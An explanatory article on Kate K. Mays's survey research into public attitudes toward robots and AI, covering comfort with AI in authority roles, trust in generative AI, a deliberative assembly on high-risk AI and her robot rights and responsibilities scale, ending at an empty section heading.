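# Kate K. Mays: research on public attitudes toward robots and AI

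## Her training, academic posts and research questions

Kate K. Mays is a communication researcher at the University of Vermont who studies how people judge robots and artificial intelligence (AI). She mostly uses surveys and usually works with co-authors. Pollsters have long asked the public whether AI is a good thing and whether governments should regulate it. Mays studies the attitudes behind such answers, asking whether a person's reaction to a robot depends more on the robot or on the person, and whether people would give robots rights or only duties. In 2024 she also worked on a survey that asked AI researchers and the US public whether AI systems could have subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive or feel from a first-person point of view.

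These questions matter in practice. A company that gives its robot a friendly face assumes that design can win people over. A legislature that cites public opinion on AI assumes that the opinion is about the technology and will last for a while. Both assumptions are less likely to hold if people's answers mostly reflect their own personality, experience and beliefs about what machines are.

### From news research to robots

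Mays earned a BA from Georgetown University in 2010, with a double major in English and American Studies, and edited a student publication there. She then joined the staff of *Academic Medicine*, a journal in Washington, and continued to edit for it as a freelancer until 2016. She earned an MA in 2015 and a PhD in 2021, both from Boston University. These dates and those of her later posts come from her November 2024 CV.

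Both Boston degrees are in Emerging Media Studies, a branch of communication research on media so new that people are still forming habits around them. These include social networks, smartphones, virtual reality and AI. Mays stayed on as a visiting assistant professor in 2021–22, when she taught media theory and research projects to master's students and taught a doctoral course on AI and society.

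Her early research was mostly about news and social media rather than robots. From 2015 to 2019 she was a research assistant to Lei Guo, who studies agenda setting, or how news coverage influences which issues the public thinks important. With Guo and a group of computer scientists, Mays worked on news about gun violence and on "crowdcoding", in which many online workers each label a small share of a large set of social media posts. Boston University's *Kate Mays*, a profile from her doctoral years, lists this work on journalism and politics alongside a dissertation on how people perceive robots and AI in everyday life.

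The other strand came through James E. Katz, the director of Boston's Division of Emerging Media Studies, for whom she worked as a research assistant from 2017 to 2020. Their first large joint project was still about news. They edited *Journalism & Truth in an Age of Social Media* (Oxford University Press, 2019) and wrote its introduction and conclusion together. But they soon turned to studying machines. Katz co-wrote eight of the eighteen peer-reviewed papers in her CV, including national surveys on comfort with AI in positions of authority and on trust in generative AI.

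Her conference papers show roughly when she turned to robots and AI. In 2018 Mays presented "Possibility or peril?", on perceptions of artificially intelligent agents, at a meeting on human-machine communication. Researchers in that field treat the machine as a participant in communication, whereas older media research treated it as a channel between two people. A paper with Katz and S. Krongard on fear of robots followed in 2019. In 2020 she had four papers on robots or AI at the International Communication Association's conference and its preconference, including one on gendered robots and one comparing Taiwan with mainland China. She also kept working on her older subject, publishing a paper with Guo on gun violence and political expression as late as 2023.

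*Humanizing robots?* (Mays and Cummings, 2021), Mays's doctoral dissertation, addressed a conflict between two expectations. Films and books have for decades shown robots as a threat to human primacy, while research on other technologies suggests that people will respond to robots socially. According to its subtitle, the dissertation studied the influence of appearance and status. The library record also lists James Cummings, a Boston professor and frequent co-author, as an author. Two years later the pair published an article on the same theme. According to Boston University's summary (2023), they found that the robots' features mattered less than the traits of the people judging them.

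### How an attitude survey works

Nearly all of Mays's findings about robots and AI depend on a few tools of survey research. In an attitude survey, researchers write a statement, give each of a fixed set of answers a score, and ask people to choose an answer. The people surveyed are a sample chosen to resemble a larger population.

Mays co-authored *Preliminary Survey Results*, published in April 2023, with Noemi Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues. Dreksler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, ran the survey and later led the 2024 survey on AI and subjective experience. The team asked 13,350 people in the United States and ten European countries how far they agreed that AI "is a technology that requires careful management". The researchers scored "totally agree" as 2, "tend to agree" as 1, and the two degrees of disagreement as −1 and −2, with a separate option for people who did not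 know.

No online sample matches a population exactly, so researchers weight the answers. Suppose women are half the population but 60% of the sample. Each woman's answer then counts for 50/60, or about 0.83, and each man's for 50/40, or 1.25. Dreksler and colleagues weighted their US data by age, race, education and past presidential vote, among other things.

After weighting, 91% of the whole sample agreed. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because few people would oppose careful management of anything, and Dreksler and colleagues concede that the wording encourages people to agree. The change over time is better evidence, since any fault in the wording should affect both years about equally. In the United States, agreement rose from 83% in 2018 to 91% in 2023, and the share who "totally" agreed rose from 52% to 71%.

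A single question is an unreliable measure, because one respondent may misread it and another may dislike a word in it. To measure anything more complex than agreement with one sentence, researchers therefore build a survey scale, which is a set of questions about the same attitude. They add up or average the scores so that the effects of each question's wording partly cancel out. For example, a made-up scale of unease about robots could have one item on talking to a robot, one on sharing a room with it and one on leaving a child in its care. Someone who scores high on all three is probably uneasy about robots, but someone who scores high only on the third may just be careful with children.

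Researchers usually use factor analysis to work out which questions belong together. They start with the correlation between each pair of questions, which measures how closely people's answers to one follow their answers to the other. They then look for a small number of unseen "factors" that would produce those correlations. Each question gets a loading on each factor, a number that measures how strongly the two go together. With only one factor, the predicted correlation between two questions is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 imply a correlation of 0.56. If six questions fall into two groups of three, with high correlations inside each group and almost none between them, it takes two factors to fit the correlations.

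Researchers use their judgment to decide how many factors to keep and to name each one based on the questions that load on it. Someone else could choose a different name for the same loadings. A factor can also reflect similar wording in the questions more than a shared attitude, so a scale is more trustworthy once its structure has been found again in a new sample.

The difference between experimental effects and correlations matters for Mays's work. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to see different robots. If the groups' average answers differ by more than chance would explain, the robot is the likely cause. Researchers can't randomly assign people a personality or a childhood, so when a study links attitudes to respondents' traits, the link is a correlation, and something else about those people may explain it.

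### Syracuse and the public assembly

In 2022 Mays moved to Syracuse University as a postdoctoral researcher at the Autonomous Systems Policy Institute. The university had founded the institute in 2019, after its first director, Jamie Winders, spoke with about 100 industry leaders, advocates and policymakers. Syracuse University's *Amid the Rapid Rise of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports that they repeatedly mentioned a lack of work on the wider effects of these technologies and on how the public sees them. Mays already studied public perception, and at Syracuse she added a method that lets people learn about AI before they give their opinions.

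The political scientist Baobao Zhang was building a public assembly there, in which randomly selected residents hear experts, deliberate and report their conclusions. Zhang led the project with the nonpartisan Center for New Democratic Processes, supported by a fellowship of up to $200,000 over two years from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Futures. She began her case for the assembly, in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, by arguing that most poll respondents have neither the time nor the background to think a policy question through, and that a focus group lasts only a few hours.

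The US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence met by video for about 40 hours over eight days in October 2023. The team picked forty people from about 2,000 survey respondents. Zhang planned to draw them from those who volunteered, using an algorithm that balanced an equal chance for everyone against a good spread of gender, race and region. The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub at George Washington University notes that the organisers paid participants for their time. An unpaid week of meetings would have excluded many people with jobs or children.

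The forty participants came from 21 states and from across the political spectrum. Eight computer scientists and AI ethicists testified to them about how AI systems work and what the law was at the time. The experts also covered four kinds of AI system, each using a different type of data: search histories, health records, images of faces, and administrative data. The participants then had to decide how to assess the risk of such systems, which harms count as serious, and who should be responsible for them.

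Zhang (2024) reported in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* that participants saw benefits and dangers in the same systems. For example, they valued AI in medical diagnosis but worried about wrong diagnoses and discrimination against marginalised groups. They held users responsible for misuse, but a larger share thought that developers and deploying organisations should be accountable when a system causes harm. Most wanted government agencies and courts, not the developers, to decide who is to blame. The group also came to agree that a system that violates people's human or civil rights does serious harm even if it is "technically correct". In Syracuse University's *Who Gets to Govern AI?*, Zhang later described the conclusion that general-purpose systems carry more risk than systems built for one narrow task, because their many uses make the harms hard to foresee.

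An assembly of forty people is very weak evidence of national opinion. In a simple random sample of that size, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, compared with about 1.5 points for a sample of 4,000. The assembly is better evidence of what ordinary people conclude once they have the facts and some time, though the organisers' choice of experts and topics could have steered them. Zhang also reports that by the end nearly all participants felt informed enough to tell someone what AI is and does, but this was their own assessment, and people can become more confident without learning as much as they think.

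A comparison group helps with part of this, because it lets researchers separate the effect of deliberating from changes in opinion that were happening across the country anyway. In October 2025, for *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss proposals in Colorado's AI law, and compared the results with those of control groups.

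Mays's documented role in the Syracuse assembly was as a presenter. In 2023, before the assembly met, she was on the programme of FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness and accountability, in a session with Zhang, Sarah Atwood and Kyle Bozentko of the Center for New Democratic Processes, and David Robinson of OpenAI. They planned to discuss what participation costs, who bears the cost, and how to shield the experts who explain a system from the powerful actors already designing it. On December 13, 2023, members of the assembly team presented their report and a national survey at a launch event hosted by Brookings, a Washington think tank. Mays lists the event among her invited talks, with Atwood, Bozentko and Zhang as fellow speakers. By then she had left Syracuse for Vermont.

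### Vermont and the public's values

Mays has been an assistant professor in the University of Vermont's Department of Community Development and Applied Economics, part of its college of agriculture, since 2023. Some of her work there has turned to local issues. She has taught a course on AI for sustainable communities and spoken to the state's town and city managers about AI in local government. Since 2024 she has held a $60,000 award through the Vermont Agricultural Experiment Station.

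According to the University of Vermont page *Kate Mays*, her underlying research question is how to make sure powerful technology develops in a way that "aligns with the public's values". She wants both public and expert opinion to inform technology and policy, and she still works with Syracuse on deliberative studies of AI risk.

The aim depends on the public having values definite enough to align with. Zhang stresses that people from different backgrounds can disagree about what is best for society, and gives this as a reason for deliberation. It is also unclear which opinion should count. Surveys record what people think now, often about machines they have never encountered, and this may differ from what a few of them think after a week of instruction in an assembly. If it does, a policymaker who wants to follow the public has to choose between the two, and more data of either kind will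 not settle the choice.

Mays has also become openly sceptical of the idea that the public has no choice about AI. On June 16, 2026 she sat on the keynote panel of a Vermont conference on AI and rural economies, before an audience of more than 600. When the moderators asked whether AI was inescapable, Matt Dunne of the Center on Rural Innovation pointed to what it could do for small rural start-ups. Mays saw "top down efforts to make us think that AI is inevitable", meant to get the tools into people's work, according to the University of Vermont's *RISE Summit 2026 Explores the Possibilities and Promise of AI* (2026).

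## Whether attitudes depend on the person or the machine

Researchers disagree about why some people like a robot and others don't. Some think the cause is mainly the machine, and that people will respond socially to one with a face, a voice or a name. Others think it is mainly the person's personality, experience with technology and firm ideas about what robots are. Mays's studies mostly support the second view, though some of her results fit the first better.

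### Social cues in the machine

The first view grew out of experiments that Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues ran at Stanford University in the 1990s, under the name "computers are social actors". In the best known experiment, people completed a session on a desktop computer and then rated its performance. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer rated it more favourably than those who used a different one, as if they were being polite to it. In other experiments, people applied social rules about gender and team membership to computers. Because the participants knew they were dealing with machines, Nass and Reeves thought the behaviour was automatic. On their account, human brains evolved when anything that talked and took turns was a person, so people apply social rules before they stop to think.

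If that is right, a more human-like machine should get a stronger social response. Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch tested this for robots in a 2021 meta-analysis of 187 effects from 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. On average, human-like design had a medium-sized positive effect on how people perceived and responded to robots. It did not reliably improve task performance, empathy or how safe people felt, and it helped more consistently when the robot's job was social.

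Appearance can also change how people divide work. In *Whose Job Is It Anyway* (Hinds, Roberts and Jones, 2004), 292 students did a task with a person, a human-like robot or a machine-like robot that had the status of subordinate, peer or supervisor. A hidden operator controlled both robots and spoke for them. The same man played the human partner, using the same script. Students kept more responsibility for themselves when they worked with the machine-like robot, especially when it was their subordinate.

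Looking human can also make people view a robot less favorably. Ferrari and colleagues argued in 2016 that robots built to resemble people blur a distinction people care about, between humans and everything else. According to ISPR's *Study* (2016), a summary from the International Society for Presence Research, people felt more threatened the more human-like the robot was. This effect still comes from the machine's design, but it works through a belief about what makes humans special, which some people may hold more strongly than others.

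### The robots Mays varied

In *The Power of Personal Ontologies* (2023), Mays and Cummings tested both views in one study. They varied a robot's gender, how human its body looked, and its status relative to the respondent. They also measured respondents' past experience with robots, their personality, and their sense of efficacy, meaning how able they felt to manage things, including technology. The outcome was humanization, which covered how much people liked the robot, how human it seemed, and whether they thought it was entitled to rights.

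People who had encountered robots in real life humanized them more, as did people who felt competent with technology, according to Boston University. People with a more internal locus of control (a stronger belief that their own actions decide what happens to them) humanized robots less, as did people with a negative view of robots in the media. Mays and Cummings concluded that a respondent's personal ontology, the set of beliefs about what kind of thing a robot is, matters more than the robot's features. They limited this claim to the present, which is sensible because few people have lived with a social robot.

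In *Authentic impediments*, Mays (2024) studied fear of robots, or "robophobia", in an online experiment that varied a robot's human-likeness (two levels), gender (two) and status (three). None of these features had a significant effect on robophobia. The strongest predictors were people's beliefs about robots' morality, agency and threat to human identity, along with ideas absorbed from the media. People with a more internal locus of control, higher neuroticism (a tendency to worry and be tense) or less confidence with technology were also more afraid.

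A separate online study of 433 people offers some independent support for the finding about media. Those who knew of more negatively portrayed fictional robots were more likely to expect real robots to become a threat. Georgia Tech researchers found little gender bias toward robots in two online studies published in 2020, which is consistent with the finding that making a robot male or female did not change how much people feared it.

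The two articles and the 2021 dissertation all examine appearance and status, and the two articles vary the same three features. All three works may well report different outcomes of a single experiment, so it is safer to count them as one test of whether robot features matter than as three separate tests that agree.

Comparing the effects of features and traits also requires statistical care. Suppose researchers show half of a sample a human-like robot and the other half a machine-like one, and average liking is half a standard deviation higher in the first group, which psychologists call a medium effect. Appearance would still account for only about 6% of the variance in liking, because people within each group differ a lot. A robot maker would be pleased with that result, but a researcher comparing shares of variance could fairly say that appearance mattered much less than personality.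 The humanization finding therefore conflicts less with the meta-analysis than it first seems. The result on fear is harder to reconcile because Mays detected no effect of the features on it.

Other features might have had a larger effect. Kuster and colleagues, in *I saw it on YouTube*, showed 160 people four popular videos of Boston Dynamics robots and one of a Roomba vacuum cleaner. Their results suggest that unexpectedly human-like abilities may do more than a robot's looks to make people see a mind in it. Mays varied the robot's appearance and where it stood in relation to the respondent, but not its abilities. Appearance has also had an effect in at least one online test. Letheren and colleagues (2021), in *Robots should be seen and not heard*, collected 953 responses to written scenarios about household robots and found that people preferred the more human-like ones.

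The questions about the beliefs that did predict fear may overlap with the questions about fear itself. Agreeing that robots threaten human identity is close to saying "I am afraid of robots", so the overlap may explain part of a strong correlation between the two answers. Locus of control is a better test of the person-centred view because the questions that measure it do not mention robots.

### Comfort with AI in eight roles

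Locus of control also stood out in an earlier, larger survey that involved no robot. For *AI as a boss?* (2022), Mays, Lei, Giovanetti and Katz surveyed 2,254 Americans in February and March 2019, using quotas to make the sample resemble the national population. They defined AI agents as smart computers that act on their own decisions. Respondents rated how comfortable they would be with such an agent in each of eight roles, from personal assistant to leader of the country.

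Most respondents did not like the idea of taking orders from an AI. At least 70% were uncomfortable with AI as a country leader, mayor, company leader or manager. The figure fell to 58% for a work advisor, 47% for a co-worker and 36% for a personal assistant. Personal assistant was the only one of these roles in which more people were comfortable with AI (39%) than uncomfortable.

Factor analysis sorted most of the roles into two groups. Mays and her co-authors called the four positions of authority "AI power" and the co-worker, assistant and work advisor "AI peer". They left out the therapist, which fitted neither group well. The evidence for two separate attitudes is weak, though. A factor's eigenvalue measures how much of the variation in the answers the factor captures, and a common rule is to keep a factor only if its eigenvalue is above 1, the amount that a single question contributes.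 The first factor's eigenvalue was 5.77 and the second's was 1.04. The data could also reflect a single attitude to AI that gets more negative as the role gets more powerful.

The team then used regression, which estimates how closely each trait is related to comfort while holding the others constant. Together, the traits explained about 25% of the variance in comfort with AI in power and about 20% in comfort with AI as a peer. The table shows roughly how many percentage points each group of traits added.

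| Traits | AI in power | AI as a peer |
|---|---|---|
| General efficacy (locus of control, nervousness about communicating) | 15.7 | 4.6 |
| Technological efficacy (confidence with technology, fear of robots) | 3.2 | 10.3 |
| Demographics | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Extraversion and neuroticism | 2.0 | 0.6 |

Locus of control had the largest coefficient for AI in power, at −0.29. A person one standard deviation above average in internal control would therefore be about 0.29 standard deviations less comfortable with an AI leader or manager, other traits being equal. The coefficient for an AI peer was about half as large, at −0.14. Some older research linked internal control to more positive views of computers. Mays and her co-authors suggest that autonomous AI is different because people who like to be in charge see it as something outside their control. That would also explain why the link is stronger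 when the AI is the boss.

The result for AI as a peer is less impressive than it looks in the table. Much of the 10.3 points probably comes from fear of robots, which had the largest coefficient in that model (−0.27) and which the team added to the analysis later. A link between fearing robots and not wanting to work beside an AI is not very informative.

People who get nervous in conversations or when giving speeches were more comfortable with AI in power, and so were extraverts, which is odd because nervous speakers are seldom extraverts. Mays and her co-authors tentatively suggest that AI doesn't set off the same anxiety in nervous speakers because it doesn't feel like a stand-in for a human. They may be right, but when two predictors are closely related, a regression can give them coefficients that neither would have alone, so both results need to be replicated.

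The survey also invited comments, and 482 were usable. Many said that AI lacks something a leader or therapist needs, such as empathy, common sense, morals or life experience. Others thought it better than people at calculation, translation or organising information, and would let it advise but not decide. Some worried less about AI than about who programs it or might hack it. The comments fit the idea of a personal ontology quite well, because people based their views of what AI should do on what they thought it was.

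Even so, the biggest difference in the survey came from the AI's role. The same respondents were overwhelmingly uncomfortable with an AI manager but split nearly evenly on an AI assistant. *Authentic impediments*, by contrast, found that a robot's status had no significant effect on fear. The results may differ partly because fear and comfort are different outcomes, and partly because of how the studies were designed. Everyone in the 2019 survey rated all the roles in sequence, which invites people to compare them, and the order could have influenced the answers. A person who sees only one robot has no such comparison to make. Mays and her co-authors suggested giving different roles to different groups.

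### Able, but in whose interest?

Novozhilova, Mays, Paik and Katz (2024) surveyed 1,506 Americans in August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out. About 40% of them had tried a tool that generates text or images. The survey covered five tasks each in healthcare, education and the creative arts. Respondents rated AI's ability to do each task and its benevolence, meaning whether the AI would act in the best interest of the person it was serving.

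Overall, people trusted AI's ability more than its benevolence. The gap was widest in education. Respondents were happier with AI drafting essays or answering students' questions than with AI doing a teacher's work, such as planning lessons. In healthcare, they preferred AI that helps with diagnosis or research, and they rated AI therapy lowest of all tasks for both ability and benevolence. They thought AI was very capable of making art but rated its benevolence low, and one person objected that the systems had used artists' work without consent.

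Age, gender and education explained little. People who felt they knew a lot about AI rated its ability higher in all three fields, with a coefficient of 0.26 in healthcare and 0.17 in the other two. Respondents also took a short test in which they said which of five technologies used AI. Their scores were more weakly linked to trust in ability, with coefficients between 0.07 and 0.11, and had no significant link to trust in benevolence. Feeling knowledgeable about AI may therefore matter more than actual knowledge of it, although a five-item test is a crude measure of knowledge, which would itself weaken the link.

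Education was an exception in one respect: people who felt better informed about AI, or more familiar with it, were less likely to think classroom AI was benevolent. This counts against the idea that people will trust AI more as they get to know it. It also shows that the effect of a person's traits can vary with how the AI is used, since the same kind of confidence went with more trust in a medical AI's intentions and less trust in a classroom AI's.

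Some of the distrust was directed at the people behind AI rather than at AI itself. One respondent thought AI very capable but added that "the person(s) who programmed the AI is the concern". Novozhilova and her co-authors connect the low ratings for benevolence to falling trust in technology companies. Their regressions did not include trust in companies, so the evidence for this in their own data comes mainly from respondents' comments. If they are right, attitudes depend on the organisation behind the machine as well as on the person and the machine, and a friendlier design or a more confident user would do little to reduce distrust of that organisation.

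The field also mattered in a US experiment with 1,491 people, which compared the effect of news about AI with that of news about other scientific advances. People trusted the AI advances less, with the smallest gap in medicine and the largest in dating. According to Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, people's understanding of AI, their view of its usefulness and the emotions it aroused accounted for 90% of the gap in medicine, 64% in dating and 46% in linguistics. In medicine, the most important single factor was a lack of excitement; in dating, it was doubt about the benefit to society; and in linguistics, it was fear. Personality made no difference to the gap in linguistics, but in medicine more agreeable people mistrusted AI more. The traits that matter therefore seem to change with the use, which counts against any general claim that traits prevail.

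### Real robots and real chatbots

Nobody in Mays's online experiment met a robot, which could easily favour the person-centred view. Respondents have to imagine most of what a robot would be like from films, past experience and their own temperament, while a real one moves, makes noise and gets things wrong. When students worked with robots in Hinds and colleagues' study, the robots' appearance did affect how much responsibility the students kept.

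Even when people meet a robot in person, its features may not have large effects on their attitudes. In *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust* (2025), Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues had people interact with Pepper, a child-sized humanoid, in one of two conditions designed to make it seem more or less autonomous. The difference changed how sincere people thought Pepper was but had no significant effect on other aspects of trust. A robot's physical presence is therefore not enough to support the view that attitudes depend on the machine. The effect depends on the feature and on what researchers ask about it.

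One-time surveys also cannot establish the direction of cause. People who have met robots humanize them more, perhaps because contact changed their minds, or perhaps because people who already like robots seek them out. Researchers could settle this by randomly assigning some people to spend time with a robot and measuring their attitudes before and after. Reverse causation is less plausible for locus of control, since disliking robots is unlikely to make people believe they control their own lives, but some other trait could cause both.

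In 2023 Evelien Heyselaar repeated the old Stanford politeness experiment and found that people no longer treated a desktop computer as a social partner. She suggested that the effect may hold only for technology that is still new. Mays and Cummings, however, found that people with more experience tended to humanize robots more. The suggestion and the finding could both hold if a few encounters with a robot make it seem more human and years of daily use make it seem less so, but no one has followed robot owners long enough to find out.

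Mays's results on confidence with technology have been consistent so far. People with more of it were more comfortable with AI in 2019 and trusted its ability more in 2023, after many people had tried a chatbot. The results on age have been less consistent. Younger people were slightly more comfortable with AI in the 2019 survey, with coefficients of only −0.06 and −0.05. In 2023 age was related to attitudes only in education, where older people thought AI more benevolent. In a nationally representative US survey, Katz (not Mays's co-author of that name), Abdelgawad and colleagues (2025) found that older adults saw more benefits and fewer risks in generative AI than younger adults did.

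*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, a Google Research experiment, found a similar pattern. It varied whether a chatbot used speech as well as text, and whether it called itself "I" or "the system". Under both manipulations, people aged 18 to 26 found the chatbot less human-like and less conscious than older generations did, and trusted it less. Young people may have become less positive about AI as they used it more. But the 2019 survey was about an imaginary AI mayor or co-worker, and the later studies were about tools people could already use, so the change may be due more to the different questions than to a shift in young people's attitudes.

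## Whether robots should have rights or only duties

Mays and Cummings treated the belief that a robot is entitled to rights as one sign that a person sees it as human. But someone can want robots to behave well without thinking that anyone owes them anything. Mays, Cummings and Katz later built a survey scale that measures these two views separately.

### Positions on robot rights

In philosophy, a moral patient is a being that others can wrong, and a moral agent is one that can do right or wrong. A baby is a patient but not yet an agent. The debate over robot rights is mostly about whether robots could be patients.

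One position is that a robot's rights depend on what it can feel or do. People most often cite the capacity to suffer, which is also a main argument for animal rights. *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (De Graaf and colleagues, 2022) lists others, including autonomy, rationality and the ability to tell right from wrong. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that anyone who thinks one kind of being deserves more moral consideration than another should be able to name a relevant difference between them. On this view, a robot that feels nothing may have no rights, while a later one that suffers as people do might have many.

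The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel think a robot's moral standing depends on how people relate to it. Their view doesn't require finding out whether a machine has feelings, which nobody knows how to do reliably. But it could give a lovable robot more standing than an ugly one, and a robot that did suffer could have little protection if nobody cared about it.

Others think robots should have no rights. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that people design robots and so can choose not to build any that have claims on them. She thinks it would be wrong to give robots moral status because they would then compete with humans for resources. Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk argued in 2020 that robots are artefacts that people use, not beings that can be granted or denied rights. They want the debate to focus on the people AI already harms. *Prudential reasons for designing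 entitled chatbots* describes the commercial objection that a company could not build, sell or use a robot with rights however it liked, which seems to defeat the purpose of making one.

Kim, a Carnegie Mellon researcher, thinks robot rights are a bad idea and takes the position closest to "only duties". According to Neuroscience News' *Rights or Rites?*, Kim draws on Confucianism and would instead give robots "role obligations", duties that come with the part they play.

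The law does not settle the matter either. Corporations have legal rights although they feel nothing, because treating them as persons protects the interests of people. In 2016 a committee of the European Parliament suggested giving the most advanced robots a similar status, as "electronic persons with specific rights and obligations". Politicians, AI researchers, industry leaders and others objected in an open letter. They were especially worried about creating a legal status for robots to deal with the damage robots cause.

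### What public opinion can settle

Mays, Cummings and Katz (2024) argue in *The Robot Rights and Responsibilities Scale* that, without shared legal and moral rules to follow, public attitudes should be an important part of the discussion. They add that few studies had measured these attitudes. Gunkel, Gerdes and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Should Robots Have Standing?*, also think the question should not be left to legal scholars and moral philosophers.

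How much weight public opinion deserves depends on what rights depend on. If they depend on suffering, a survey can show whether people believe robots suffer, but not whether robots actually do. If they depend on relationships, people's responses to robots help give a robot its moral standing. Even then, how people treat a robot they live with is probably better evidence than their answers about robots they have never met. Opinion matters most directly for legal rights, because a legislature can create or refuse them regardless of what robots feel, and voters can punish legislators for either choice.

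### Building the scale

Researchers who study how people interact with robots often write their own survey questions without testing them. *The human-robot interaction scale database* (Saad, Roesler and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 1,464 papers from two of the field's main conferences. About 61% of the papers used scales, and 92% of those relied on unvalidated custom ones. This makes results hard to compare, because two studies of "attitudes to robot rights" may have measured different things.

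Mays, Cummings and Katz set out to measure "attitudes related to robot rights entitlement". They began with a pool of statements, only some of which they kept, and used exploratory factor analysis to group them without deciding the groups beforehand. This produced three groups, which they named rights, responsibilities and capabilities.

The team then removed statements that did not work well. Researchers usually drop a statement if it loads weakly on every factor, or about equally on two, because it does little to measure any single attitude. The team kept thirty statements and also tested the factor structure. They published the whole initial pool, the loadings and an account of how they removed items, so others can check their choices.

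They then assessed reliability, which usually means how consistently people answer statements in the same group. A common measure is Cronbach's alpha. Its standardised version is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *k* is the number of statements in the group and *r* is the average correlation between them. For a given positive average correlation, alpha rises with the number of statements. With an average correlation of 0.3, it is 0.89 for 19 statements but only 0.68 for five. A high alpha for the 19 rights statements would therefore not show that people's views on rights are more coherent than their views on responsibilities.

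Because a reliable scale can still measure the wrong thing, the team also tested validity by comparing the three factors with other measures that theory links to them, and the results were consistent with the theory.

### The thirty statements

Respondents rate each statement on a seven-point scale. The last column of the table shows an invented respondent's average scores, assuming that 1 means strong disagreement and 7 means strong agreement.

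| Factor | Statements | Two examples | Invented respondent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights | 19 | "Robots should be allowed to vote"; "Robots should be paid for the work that they do" | 1.8 |
| Responsibilities | 5 | "Robots have a responsibility to respect human life"; the same for acting "in peaceful, non-violent ways" | 6.6 |
| Capabilities | 6 | "It is OK to create robots that can move like people"; the same for robots that "can think faster than humans can" | 4.5 |

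Suppose this person answers ten of the 19 rights statements with 1, six with 2 and three with 4, for an average of about 1.8. Their answers on responsibilities are 7, 7, 7, 6 and 6, which average 6.6. On capabilities, they accept robots that are stronger than people or see further (6 and 6) and ones that run faster or jump higher (5 and 5), but are wary of robots that move like people (3) or think faster (2), for an average of 4.5. This person firmly rejects robot rights and firmly believes that robots have duties, but the average of all thirty answers would be 3.1, which looks like mild opposition to robots in general.

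The capability statements are about whether it is acceptable to build such robots, which is close to Bryson's concern because she thinks the moral decision comes when people choose what to build. But five of the six statements are about strength, sight or movement, and the other is about speed of thought. None is about creating a robot that can suffer, which matters much more to her argument.

People may also mean different things when they agree with the responsibility statements. They may think that a robot can really owe something to others, or only that engineers should build robots that don't hurt anyone. Birhane and van Dijk could accept the second view without giving up their argument. A high responsibilities score is therefore weak evidence that someone sees robots as moral agents.

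### Weaknesses of the scale

The HRI Scale Database, on a page hosted by George Mason University, rates the *Robot's Rights and Responsibilities Scale* at 85%. Trained raters found that it met 11 of the database's 13 criteria for good development and reporting. Ratings in the database run from 15% to 100%, so 85% is high, although Saad and colleagues found that newer scales tend to score better. They also warn against choosing a scale by its rating alone.

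The scale failed two criteria, one of which required at least ten respondents for every statement in the initial pool. That pool held more than 30 statements, so the team needed more than 300 people. In a small sample, chance correlations can cause a statement to be assigned to the wrong factor. Raters also mark this criterion as failed if a paper does not report meeting it, so the failure does not prove that the sample was too small.

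The other failure was that the final statements do not capture the concept as the team defined it. The raters left no comment, but the likely reason is that the definition covers only entitlement to rights, while 11 of the 30 statements are about duties or capabilities. According to Mays's CV, the team presented the work in 2022 as the "Perceived Robot Rights Entitlement scale". The published title fits the statements better than the definition does. Saad and colleagues found that raters disagreed most often about this sort of criterion, so this failure is the more debatable of the two.

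The rating does not cover a problem with the statements' wording. All but one of the rights statements begin "Robots should", all the responsibility statements begin "Robots have a responsibility to", and all the capability statements begin "It is OK to create robots that". This repetition within each group could make the three factors look more distinct than the attitudes behind them. All thirty statements also favour robots having the right, duty or capability, so people who tend to agree with any statement will score high on all three factors. Rewording some statements, reversing others and testing them on a new sample would show how much the wording affects the results.

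### Support for rights and duties

In another survey, De Graaf and colleagues asked 439 people about 20 possible rights for robots, most of them adapted from human rights agreements, a draft declaration on animal rights and the rights of corporations. For example, they turned the right to food into a right to energy, and the right to education into a right to new capabilities. Factor analysis separated sociopolitical rights from basic robot rights. People were more willing to let robots have energy and updates than to let them vote or own property.

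Participants' willingness to grant robots rights depended on what they believed robots could think and feel, now or in the future. This fits Mays and Cummings's idea of a personal ontology and suggests that many participants reason as if rights depend on a robot's capacities.

People do not always support legal rights for an AI, even if they believe it can feel. Gunkel and his co-editors describe a US survey by Martínez and Winter that asked people to assume that sentient AI exists. Only about a third were likely to support giving it legal personhood and standing, the ability to bring a case in court.

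In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020), Lima and colleagues asked 1,270 online users about 11 possible rights. Most opposed robot rights in general but favoured protecting robots from cruelty. Participants became more positive after reading about non-human entities that already have rights, or after reading corrections of common misconceptions about robot rights. If a few sentences can change people's answers, many of them probably had no settled view, which is a reason for lawmakers to be careful with such polls.

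The finding on cruelty also shows a gap in Mays, Cummings and Katz's scale, whose 19 rights include joining a union, serving on a jury, marrying another robot and deciding when to be turned off, but not protection from abuse. Someone who would ban cruelty to robots and grant them nothing else would get almost the lowest possible rights score. A low score therefore shows that a person rejects treating robots as citizens or workers, but not whether they would give robots any moral consideration.

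People are more willing to hold machines responsible than to believe they can feel. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 participants rated 26 entities, including AI systems, animals and objects. They judged ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock, but thought a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. In general, the AI systems got higher and more varied ratings for moral agency than for the ability to feel. This supports measuring duties separately from rights. However, holding a car responsible for a crash is different from saying how it should behave. People can expect a robot to behave well and still blame its maker when it doesn't.

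### Rival scales

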